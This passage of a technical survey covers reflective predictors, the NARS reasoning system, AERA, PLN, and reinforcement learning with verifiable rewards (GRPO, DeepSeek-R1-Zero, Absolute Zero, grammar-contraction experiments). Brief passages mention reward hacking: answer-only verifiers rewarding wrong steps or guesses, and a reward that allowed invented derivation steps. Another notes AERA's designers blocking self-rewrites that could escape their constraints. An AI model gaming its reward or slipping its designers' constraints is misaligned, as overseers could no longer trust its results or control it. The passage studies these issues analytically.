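The reflective predictor learns it because its class includes a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to each second bit repeating the one before and uses the predictor's own probabilities for the other bits. Every hypothesis in the class has some weight in the mixture, say 2⁻²⁰ for this one. The predictor's probability for the whole sequence so far is then always at least 2⁻²⁰ times the hypothesis's. The two give the same probabilities to the unpredictable bits, so those cancel, and the product of the predictor's probabilities for the repeated bits can never fall below 2⁻²⁰. The predictor can therefore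 give a repeated bit a probability of 0.5 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence.

### What each construction assumes about computing power

A logical inductor needs no oracle, because an ordinary program can calculate each day's prices in a finite, though enormous, number of steps. However, its guarantees hold only against traders with much less computing time than the inductor, and its estimates of its own prices become accurate only gradually. Machines with a reflective oracle can predict others as powerful as themselves and find their own output probabilities to any accuracy from the start, but no program can replace the oracle.

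A program can approximate some reflective oracles. The program keeps revising its estimate for each query, and the estimates approach the right values, but nobody can tell how close they are at any moment. These oracles are called limit-computable, and so are the game-playing strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct from them. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one could stop an AIXI-like agent of this kind at any time and use its current answer, which makes it easier to approximate than researchers have shown AIXI to be.

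They also identify a serious limitation, which is that the agent's theory still assumes unlimited computation. Faster software would therefore be of no use to the agent, and it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

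## NARS, a reasoning system designed for too little knowledge and time

Logical inductors and reflective oracles show what a reasoner could do with far more computation than any real machine has. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has instead developed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) since the early 1990s for a machine that never has enough knowledge or time to solve its problems properly.

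In *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) turn this assumption into three requirements. The system has a fixed amount of storage and processing speed. It works in real time, so a new problem can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worth less. It is also open, meaning it accepts any information or question its language can express. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt under these conditions. A program that solves a hard problem with a method its programmers wrote for that problem isn't intelligent by this definition.

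Under this assumption, NARS can't have axioms about the world, because later experience can count against any belief. A statement's truth value therefore measures how far the system's experience supports it, not whether it matches the facts. Two copies of NARS with different experience can give the same statement different truth values even if both reason well.

### Frequency and confidence

Suppose that NARS has observed four swans, three white and one black. Its truth value for "swans are white" consists of two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

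f = w⁺ / w = 3/4 = 0.75

c = w / (w + k) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

Here w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, w is the total amount, and k is a constant, usually 1.

Confidence measures how stable the frequency is, as Wang explains in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2001). It is not the probability that the statement is true. A fifth swan would move the frequency to 0.8 if it were white and to 0.6 if it were black, a range of 0.2, which is 1 − c. If the system had seen 400 swans, 300 of them white, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be 0.998 and one more swan would hardly change the frequency. A statement for which the system has no evidence has a confidence of 0.

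In *Formalization of Evidence*, Wang (2011) argues that a single number, such as a probability, lacks the information needed to revise it. For example, 0.75 does not show whether seeing a fifth swan should change it a lot or a little. Wang is right about single numbers, but a Bayesian can keep a whole distribution over possible frequencies, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does for its agents' success rates.

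### Deduction and induction with numbers

*A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) gives an example that starts with three facts: birds are animals, robins are birds, and Tweety is a robin. Each has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, as if nine observations supported it and none opposed it.

The deduction rule takes two statements that share a term and connects the other two terms. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", it derives "robins are animals". Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives the standard formulas:

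f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

The conclusion has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Another deduction gives "Tweety is an animal" a confidence of 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. Confidence falls with each step, and after fifty such deductions it would be below 0.005. NARS is therefore badly suited to long proofs, though Wang did not design it as a theorem prover.

Induction generalizes from a case. If Tweety is a robin and Tweety is yellow, the system concludes that robins are yellow, with a frequency of 1.0 but a confidence of only 0.45. With k = 1, a single induction cannot give a confidence above 0.5. Ten independent observations like this one would together raise the confidence to about 0.89. Wang does not treat learning as a separate process, because the system learns by drawing many weak conclusions and combining them.

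### What happens to a contradiction

Now suppose that another source tells the system that Tweety is not an animal, with a frequency of 0.0 and a confidence of 0.9. The system already believes the opposite with a confidence of 0.73. If the two judgments rest on separate evidence, the revision rule pools it. Solving the formula for confidence gives w = kc/(1 − c), so the old belief is worth about 2.7 pieces of positive evidence and the new report 9 pieces of negative evidence. Together they give

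f = 2.7/11.7 ≈ 0.23

c = 11.7/12.7 ≈ 0.92

The system now mostly doubts that Tweety is an animal. In Wang's example, further inference also weakens the beliefs that led to the old conclusion. The frequencies of "birds are animals" and "Tweety is a robin" both fall from 1.0 to 0.93.

If the two judgments rest on overlapping evidence, pooling them would count some of it twice, so NARS uses a choice rule to keep only one. The rule favors simpler judgments with more positive and less negative evidence.

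A contradiction in NARS does not by itself affect unrelated beliefs, because the inference rules build conclusions from terms that occur in the premises. Conflicting reports about Tweety, for example, cannot alone produce a belief about the moon. In classical logic, a reasoner that accepts P can infer "P or Q" for any Q, such as "the moon is made of cheese", and if it also accepts "not P", it can conclude Q. NARS resembles a paraconsistent logic in blocking this inference, but it treats the conflict as mixed evidence instead of calling the statement both true and false.

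### How the system divides its time

NARS stores its beliefs and tasks under the terms that appear in them. For example, it stores "Robins are birds" under the concepts *robin* and *bird*. A task can be new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. Every concept, task and belief has a priority based on its quality, past usefulness and relevance to the current situation.

The system repeats one short cycle:

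1. It draws a concept at random, with higher-priority concepts more likely to come up.
2. It draws a task and a belief from that concept in the same way.
3. It applies whichever inference rules fit the pair.
4. It adjusts the priorities and stores some of the new tasks.

Storage is limited, so when a container is full, a new item displaces the one with the lowest priority. The system forgets that item even if it would have been useful later.

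Suppose someone asks whether robins are animals. If the system draws this question together with "robins are birds", it can derive the question of whether birds are animals. If it draws "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" first, it may reach the answer without deriving that question. The priorities and random draws determine the sequence of steps, including whether the system works backward from the question or forward from its beliefs. Asking the same question again may lead to a different sequence and even a different answer.

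NARS also has no set point at which it finishes a problem. It reports the best answer it has found and may improve on it later if the question keeps enough priority. The system is responsive because each step takes little computation and it can work on an urgent task without abandoning the others. But it may forget a belief needed to solve a problem before it has made the necessary inferences. Its priorities are also only a rough substitute for estimating the value of each computation.

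### White shoes and black ravens

A system that defines truth by evidence needs a rule for what counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives a natural rule, proposed by the philosopher Jean Nicod, that a generalization gains support from its positive instances. For example, each black raven supports "all ravens are black". In 1945, Carl Hempel found a paradox in this rule. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is a positive instance of the second statement, so it should also support the first.

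According to Crooked Timber's *Ravens and robots* (2026), most philosophers who have written about the paradox accept the conclusion, even though it looks absurd. The usual Bayesian explanation is that a white shoe supports the claim, but only very slightly, because the world contains far more non-black things than ravens.

NARS avoids the conclusion by treating the two statements as different. As Xu explains, "if A, then C" gains support from cases of A with C and loses it from cases of A without C. Cases without A do not count:

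| Observation | "Ravens are black" | "Non-black things are not ravens" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | Positive | No evidence |
| White raven | Negative | Negative |
| White shoe | No evidence | Positive |
| Black shoe | No evidence | No evidence |

Three black ravens, one white raven and 96 white shoes give "ravens are black" a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. For "things that are not black are not ravens", both values are about 0.99. Any raven that isn't black counts against both statements, but black ravens support only the first and white shoes support only the second.

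The drawback is that NARS ignores some observations that seem to matter. Suppose that a box holds ten objects, and someone takes out every object that isn't black and finds no raven among them. She now knows that any raven in the box is black, although she has not seen a raven. By direct counting, NARS has no evidence for "ravens in this box are black", so it gives the statement a confidence of 0. Even an incomplete search would test the statement, because each non-black object could have turned out to be a raven. This matters because a defender could reply that NARS never assumes that it has seen everything. Treating a passed test as no evidence seems harder to defend than treating it as very weak support, as Bayesians do.

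### Pressing a button to avoid getting hurt

NARS also reasons about goals. If its goal is to get food and pressing a button leads to food, it derives the goal of pressing the button. Xu showed in July 2026 that this can go wrong when the goal is to avoid something.

Earlier NARS designs usually expressed "avoid getting hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose the system has learned two things:

- When a light is on, pressing the button leads to getting hurt 70 percent of the time.
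- Overall, pressing the button is followed by not getting hurt 90 percent of the time.

Based on its belief about pressing overall, the system treats pressing as a way to achieve "not hurt", so it presses even when there is no danger. When the light comes on, its other belief gives it a reason not to press. But 90 percent outweighs 70 percent, so the system may still press the button to avoid getting hurt, even though pressing will then probably hurt it.

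Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity between wanting the absence of pain, which is a reason to do whatever brings that absence about, and wanting to avoid pain, which is a reason not to do whatever causes it. The proposed repair adds a separate kind of sentence, an anti-goal, for events to avoid. If pressing leads to getting hurt and getting hurt is an anti-goal, then pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The system then no longer has a strong reason to press just because nothing bad usually follows.

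Sometimes the system has to act to avoid harm, as when turning on a fan stops a machine from overheating. Xu adds a "prevent" operation for these cases. The system concludes that the fan prevents overheating only if it has evidence that the machine overheats with the fan off and does not with it on.

A minimal program behaved as expected in four tests. It pressed to get food, refrained to avoid getting hurt, pressed to prevent getting hurt, and refrained when pressing would have prevented food. Each test had 160 cycles, and in the first 80 the program tried pressing and not pressing at random. The relations held every time, so the tests did not include the mixture of 70 and 90 percent that caused the paradox. Xu's formulas give the right answer for that mixture because they produce a much more confident reason against pressing than for it. How well the repair works in a full system with many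 competing goals is still unknown.

### What NARS knows about itself

NARS has a built-in term, SELF, which at first means little more than the operations the system can perform. NARS represents "I open the door" in the same form as "John opens the door", so it can learn by imitation. In one demonstration, the system learned that Michael had sold a car and then become rich. Given the goal of becoming rich, it derived the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28. This is a bad inference from one case, but later examples of people who sold cars and stayed poor would weaken it.

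Some operations act on the system's own thinking, such as lowering its confidence in a belief or directing its attention to a concept. The system also receives records of which concepts it has considered and which tasks led to which conclusions, so it can answer questions about where a conclusion came from. Wang and his coauthors treat these records like any other experience. The resulting self-knowledge is uncertain and often inconsistent, and it leaves out most of what happens inside the system.

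This approach does not assume that everything the system believes about itself is true, an assumption that helped cause the knower paradox. But Wang and colleagues mention self-reference only as a topic related to intelligence, and do not discuss the liar sentence or any other sentence about its own truth. The system's language can place one statement inside another, as in "John knows that soccer balls are round", but they do not explain whether a statement could refer to itself or what truth value it would then have.

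### What it can learn and what stays fixed

NARS can change any of its beliefs, including the facts it receives at the start. It can also form new concepts, such as *yellow bird* from "Tweety is yellow" and "Tweety is a bird", and it keeps those that prove useful. It can combine simple operations into a skill and then use the skill as a single step. A goal it derived as a means to another goal can gradually become independent of that goal.

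In NARS, the grammar, the set of inference rules, the basic routines for memory and control, and the set of operations on the system's own thinking all stay fixed. NARS can learn "if someone sells a car, that person gets rich" and use it much like an inference rule, but only because the built-in deduction rule applies it. It can also build new procedures from given steps.

Wang and colleagues defend this limit. They think that designs such as the Gödel machine assume too much, because a system with insufficient knowledge can't be sure that a change to its own core is an improvement, and one with insufficient time can't find out. The coding agents that test their rewrites show that a system can improve without this certainty. But they can accept bad changes, and a faulty inference rule would affect every later conclusion.

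*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a related design, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), which can rewrite more of itself than NARS can. It adopts Wang's assumption that knowledge and resources are insufficient. An AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers. It builds models of its environment and of its own operation, adds new components as it learns, and removes those that perform badly. Like NARS, it uses changing priorities to divide its time among many lines of reasoning.

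AERA's designers bar the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because such a change could let it escape the constraints they set. A Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite even its utility function. Nivel and colleagues report that an AERA prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people, using speech and other signals, by observing such dialogues.

### A comparison with Probabilistic Logic Networks

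Ben Goertzel and colleagues drew partly on NARS when they developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). PLN also gives each statement two numbers, a strength and a confidence, but it assigns each term a probability as well, such as the chance that a randomly chosen bird is a goldfinch.

The extra probabilities matter most for abduction, which reasons from an observation to a possible explanation. If everyone with a certain disease coughs, and a patient coughs, the NARS abduction rule treats this as one weak piece of evidence for the disease, however rare the disease is. NARS can correct the conclusion only with other evidence. PLN uses Bayes' rule, so the rarity of the disease affects the inference itself.

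Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, asks what happens when the probabilities of the terms are almost unknown. He multiplies the two numbers in each system's truth value and compares the products in three examples:

| Inference | PLN | NARS |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Goertzel sets k to 0.5, while Wang and colleagues require at least 1. With k = 1, the NARS results fall to about 0.20 for induction and 0.07 for abduction. Goertzel's deduction formula also differs from Xu's, which would give 0.127 instead of 0.302. Goertzel finds that the two systems' individual inferences differ greatly once the probabilities of the terms are well known. His comparison doesn't test which system reaches better conclusions.

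### Evidence from working programs

NARS is open-source software. Wang lists applied projects in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, including a driver collision warning system with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the detection of unusual events in city data with Cisco. Both combined NARS with other techniques, so their success would not by itself show how much NARS contributed.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems in English. The task in each is to decide from some facts and rules whether a claim is true, false or uncertain. The 400 easy problems take one or two steps of reasoning, the 300 medium ones three to five, and the 300 hard ones six to nine. A program translates a logical version of each problem into the language of NARS. OpenNARS for Applications, a fast implementation of NARS, then runs for 20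 cycles before it receives the question.

The benchmark does not measure how well NARS reasons, because Gabriel and Wang kept only problems on which the program had already given the expected answer. They do not report how many problems they discarded. If the program gave no answer, that also counted as "uncertain", so a problem with that label could pass even if the program had made no progress on it. The scoring ignores confidence and counts any frequency of at least 0.5 as "true", including when the evidence is evenly divided.

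The translation can also change a problem's meaning. It turns "if A, then B or C" into two stronger rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". Filtering by the final answer removes translations that gave a wrong result but keeps faulty ones that happened to give the right one. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that the translation covers only part of logic, that the problems are synthetic, and that different time limits or thresholds could change the answers.

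They also trained a small language model, Phi-2, to choose among the three answers directly from the English text, without using NARS. They describe its behavior as encouraging but give no accuracy figures. The benchmark and Xu's four tests show that NARS can produce intended conclusions on selected problems, but they don't show how often it would succeed on other problems or whether its priorities use limited time better than another method would.

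## Language models that learn to reason from rewards

NARS keeps the inference rules that Wang wrote for it, however much it learns. A language model has no list of inference rules. It uses billions of learned weights to get from one line of a solution to the next, and further training can change all of them. Developers now often train models by rewarding right answers without showing how to reach them. Does this training produce reasoning that the model did not already have?

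### Learning from a group of attempts

Training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts questions whose answers can be checked by a program called the verifier, which is fixed and separate from the model. Each update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less so.

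A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24, which is 408:

| Attempt | 17 × 20 | 17 × 4 | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 68 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
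| 2 | 350 | 58 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 350 | 68 | 418 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 340 | 58 | 398 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for attempts 1 and 2 and −1 for attempts 3 and 4. The update raises the probability of every token in the first two attempts and lowers it for every token in the last two. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

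A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. If only one of the four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73, and each failure's would have been −0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The verifier checks only the final answer, so attempt 2 earns the full reward even though both of its products are wrong.

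### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with this method. Training began from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had already learned from a great deal of human text, so accounts claiming that R1-Zero learned to reason without a base model are wrong. The team skipped the usual middle stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

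Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Training lasted 10,400 steps and went through the questions 1.6 times, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The verifier checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming by running the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

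On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's responses became much longer, some running to thousands of tokens. It increasingly checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this.

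At one point in training, the model suddenly began writing "wait" more often. In the best-known example, it is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". Guo and colleagues present this as a striking case of a model learning to rethink. But in the part of the answer they print, the algebra before the remark is correct, and the model then starts again with the same first step. The example is therefore clearer evidence of a new habit of restarting than of the model correcting a mistake.

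R1-Zero's behavior still reflects its base model. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, which the team attributes to the languages in the base model's training text. Human text also contains many examples of people checking their work and changing their minds, so R1-Zero's versions of these behaviors may have come from the base model rather than from training with rewards.

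R1-Zero seems to have needed no worked solutions to reason well. An early version of its successor, DeepSeek-R1, learned from several thousand conversational examples and scored only 59.0 percent on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but it scored 78.8 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad where R1-Zero had scored 88.1 percent.

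### A model that sets its own tasks

R1-Zero still depended on a large supply of questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, remove this supply by having one model write the tasks as well as solve them. Every task concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1:

| Task | The model receives | The model must find |
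|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that produces it, such as 3 or −3 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also fits examples it has not seen |

When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program to find the correct output. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs in two runs. Python also checks the solutions. For abduction, it runs the program on the input the model gave as its answer, so any input that produces the right output is correct.

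The model earns a reward for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − p, but tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. A task solved in 2 of 8 attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one solved in 7 of 8 earns 0.125. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the base model could have started without it.

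The table shows average scores on standard tests of programming and mathematics before and after this training:

| Base model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

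The gains in mathematics are surprising because the model trained only on its own programming tasks. Comparable models that trained on programming questions from people improved in mathematics by an average of just 0.65 points. The 7-billion-parameter model also averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model, which trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

The way the model solved tasks also changed during training. On induction tasks, it often wrote a plan in the program's comments before writing the code. Its answers lengthened most on abduction tasks, because it tried one input after another until the output matched.

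"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The Qwen2.5-Coder models had already learned from a large amount of existing code, and people chose the three kinds of task, the reward formula and the programming language.

### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with rewards adds no reasoning paths beyond those already in the base model. Their main test uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

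To see why k matters, suppose a base model solves problem A in 2 percent of its attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 percent and lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 1.5 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99 percent chance of solving A and a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model still never solves B. On this view, training makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

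Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 AIME problems:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

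The figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because pass@k counts right answers, however the model reached them. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 23 percent of the problems in 256 attempts. The smaller base model also varies its guesses more than the trained one, giving 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts against 8.0. (Yue and colleagues also analyzed the reasoning paths, so their case does not rest on final answers alone.)

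The phrase "present in the base model" is also unclear. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, so in a trivial sense it already contains every proof. But if a solution takes 20 unusual choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.1, it will produce that solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare for training to reward. Training can still reward solutions to easier problems that need only two or three of those choices, and this may make the choices more likely on all problems. A more useful question is whether training lets the model find solutions that the base model would not find in any realistic number of attempts.

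Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model new reasoning strategies if training goes on long enough. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from artificial tasks in which a model has to combine functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), sympathize with both arguments but see a gap in the evidence, because when a large pretrained model does something new, it is usually unclear whether its training text contained similar examples.

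### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on text they had generated themselves. The text follows a grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into one to three strings, such as

a → qs, q → nd, s → iq.

Each string belongs to only one letter, so it can contract back to that letter. The base model learned from long chains of random expansions and contractions, each applying a single rule.

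The model then had to contract a word to one letter. For example, ndiq takes three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

GRPO gave a reward of 1 if the chain was properly written and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether each step followed the grammar, so the model could have earned it by inventing a step. (The study's main text states that the model received only the starting word. The appendix adds the target letter, which would have made cheating easier.)

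The model could write at most 256 tokens. On the easiest of five levels, a solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within this limit. Level 2 required one step more than would fit, level 3 two more, and so on. To solve a harder problem, the model had to shorten the derivation. Because the researchers knew the whole grammar, a program could classify every step:

| Kind of step | Example | Why it is valid |
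|---|---|---|
| Single | qs → a | It applies one rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | It combines iq → s and then qs → a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | It applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | ndi → a | It is not valid |

Before GRPO, the base model could hardly solve the harder problems at all. The test had 80 new problems, 16 at each level:

| Attempts per problem | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
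|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

The base model failed in all 32,768 attempts on levels 4 and 5. After training only on problems from levels 1 to 3, the model solved problems on levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The trained model therefore reached solutions that extensive sampling of the base model did not find. This is a more useful test than whether the base model's chance of success was exactly zero, which the result does not show.

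At first, the model mainly got better at applying single rules. Macro steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later. The model kept finding new macros throughout training, fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, though, most of the macros it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of procedures that it could apply to new words.

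### Copying successes is not enough

The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. With this method, the model improved faster at first and then stalled, especially on the harder problems. It attempted many shortcuts, but a large share of them were spurious.

GRPO does better because it also uses the failures. Take any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut. Let n of the G attempts at a problem succeed, and let the feature occur in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside the cap and the penalty, GRPO makes the feature more common if

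k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive and less common if it is negative. In the attempts at 17 × 24, the wrong product 350 occurs in one of the two successes and one of the two failures. The difference is zero, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it. If it had occurred in both failures, the difference would have been −0.5. Imitation would copy the 350 from attempt 2 in either case.

GRPO can still encourage a bad step based on a single group of attempts. For example, it would have encouraged 350 if that number had happened to occur only in attempt 2. The method relies on bad steps leading to wrong answers more often than good steps do over many problems.

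### Procedures that carry over to new cases

In the grammar, a macro is always the same string of letters, so the model might have memorized the strings that earned rewards. To test whether a model could learn something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations made-up names and changed the variable names from problem to problem. First they taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Then they trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting each solution to 128 tokens.

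Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels, respectively, with only 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and a check of every step found no solution that depended on an error.

The table shows how far the macros carried over. Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". X and Y can be any part of a circuit.

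| Simplification | Required in training | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned a reusable operation, since it applied the required macros correctly to different variables every time. It also extended the idea to X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y), which nobody had demonstrated or required. But in that case, as in the two required ones, part of the circuit always has the same value and can be removed. The model never simplified (X ∧ Y) ∨ X, which requires a different insight.

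### A few decisions in each answer

Training may change very little of what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B together on the same unfinished answer. Where both gave the highest probability to the same next token, the base model wrote the next token. Where they disagreed, the answer continued with the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, yet the combination achieved 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The researchers compared this with simpler changes to the base model:

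| Version | AIME problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, produced 35 percent of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably prompts the base model to answer in a more careful style that it could already produce. This supports the view that training partly brings out existing abilities.

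The later choices mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But forcing the base model to write "wait" whenever it began a new heading after a formula cut its score to 4.5 percent. Writing "wait" helps only when there is something to check, so how often R1-Zero writes it is poor evidence of better reasoning.

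The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model's four percent came to about 250 tokens per answer. Each of these tokens changed the text that the base model continued from, and the combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own. Most of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, openings and pauses made up only 2.1 percent of the replacements.

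The combination also solved 67.5 percent of the problems in 256 attempts, 6.1 points more than the trained model. The gain from training therefore need not narrow the range of solutions. The combination's lead over the base model, 5.9 points, could still be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found reasoning that the base model could never produce.

### Weak base models gain less

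If training builds procedures from steps the model already knows, what the base model knows should limit the result. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this by changing the text their base model learned from. When contractions were rare, GRPO never reliably produced macro or parallel steps. It also failed when contractions were as common as in text that did lead to these shortcuts, but fewer of them directly followed one another. The base model had to see contractions in sequence before it could learn to combine them. In *Absolute Zero*, larger models gained more from training, which is consistent with this.

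Chen, Li and Niu (2025) report in *rSIM* that GRPO fails with some very small models. When they trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, its reward on a set of competition problems rose to about 0.3 and then fell to zero. They blame a lack of reasoning strategies such as self-reflection, which they count by searching answers for keywords. But the count was also zero for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that solved 77 percent of the problems, so it is a poor measure of ability. They also used a learning rate four times as high for the smallest model as for the 7-billion-parameter one, which alone might have made training unstable.

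Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a second model that picks one of nine strategies before each step of the solution. With this help and joint training of the two models, a Llama model with one billion parameters improved its score from 30.6 to 57.0 percent. People wrote the nine strategies, so a weak model can improve a great deal when it is given part of the method.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects how much a model improves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts. Training on problems the model solved only some of the time helped most, and training on those it never solved helped least. Leaving out the hardest problems gave better results than using the full set. Some hard problems did harm because the model's rare successes on them came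 from guesses or shortcuts. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning, and earned the full reward.

### What still comes from outside

Much of this training reaches only the first grade of self-developed reasoning, in which a system learns to choose better among methods it already has. The macros reach the second grade, because the model built procedures that nobody had given it. Each valid macro only abbreviates steps that the grammar already allowed, so any conclusion it reaches could also be reached by single steps. But with a limit of 256 tokens, a shorter derivation can allow the model to solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

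None of these experiments shows the third grade. In the grammar, a genuinely new rule would produce steps that do not follow from the old rules, and Abdulsalam and colleagues count every such step as an error. Rewards could in principle give a model a new rule of inference, because Kripke's adoption problem does not apply to training. But how well a reward for right answers guides the model to the rule depends on the verifier and the choice of problems.

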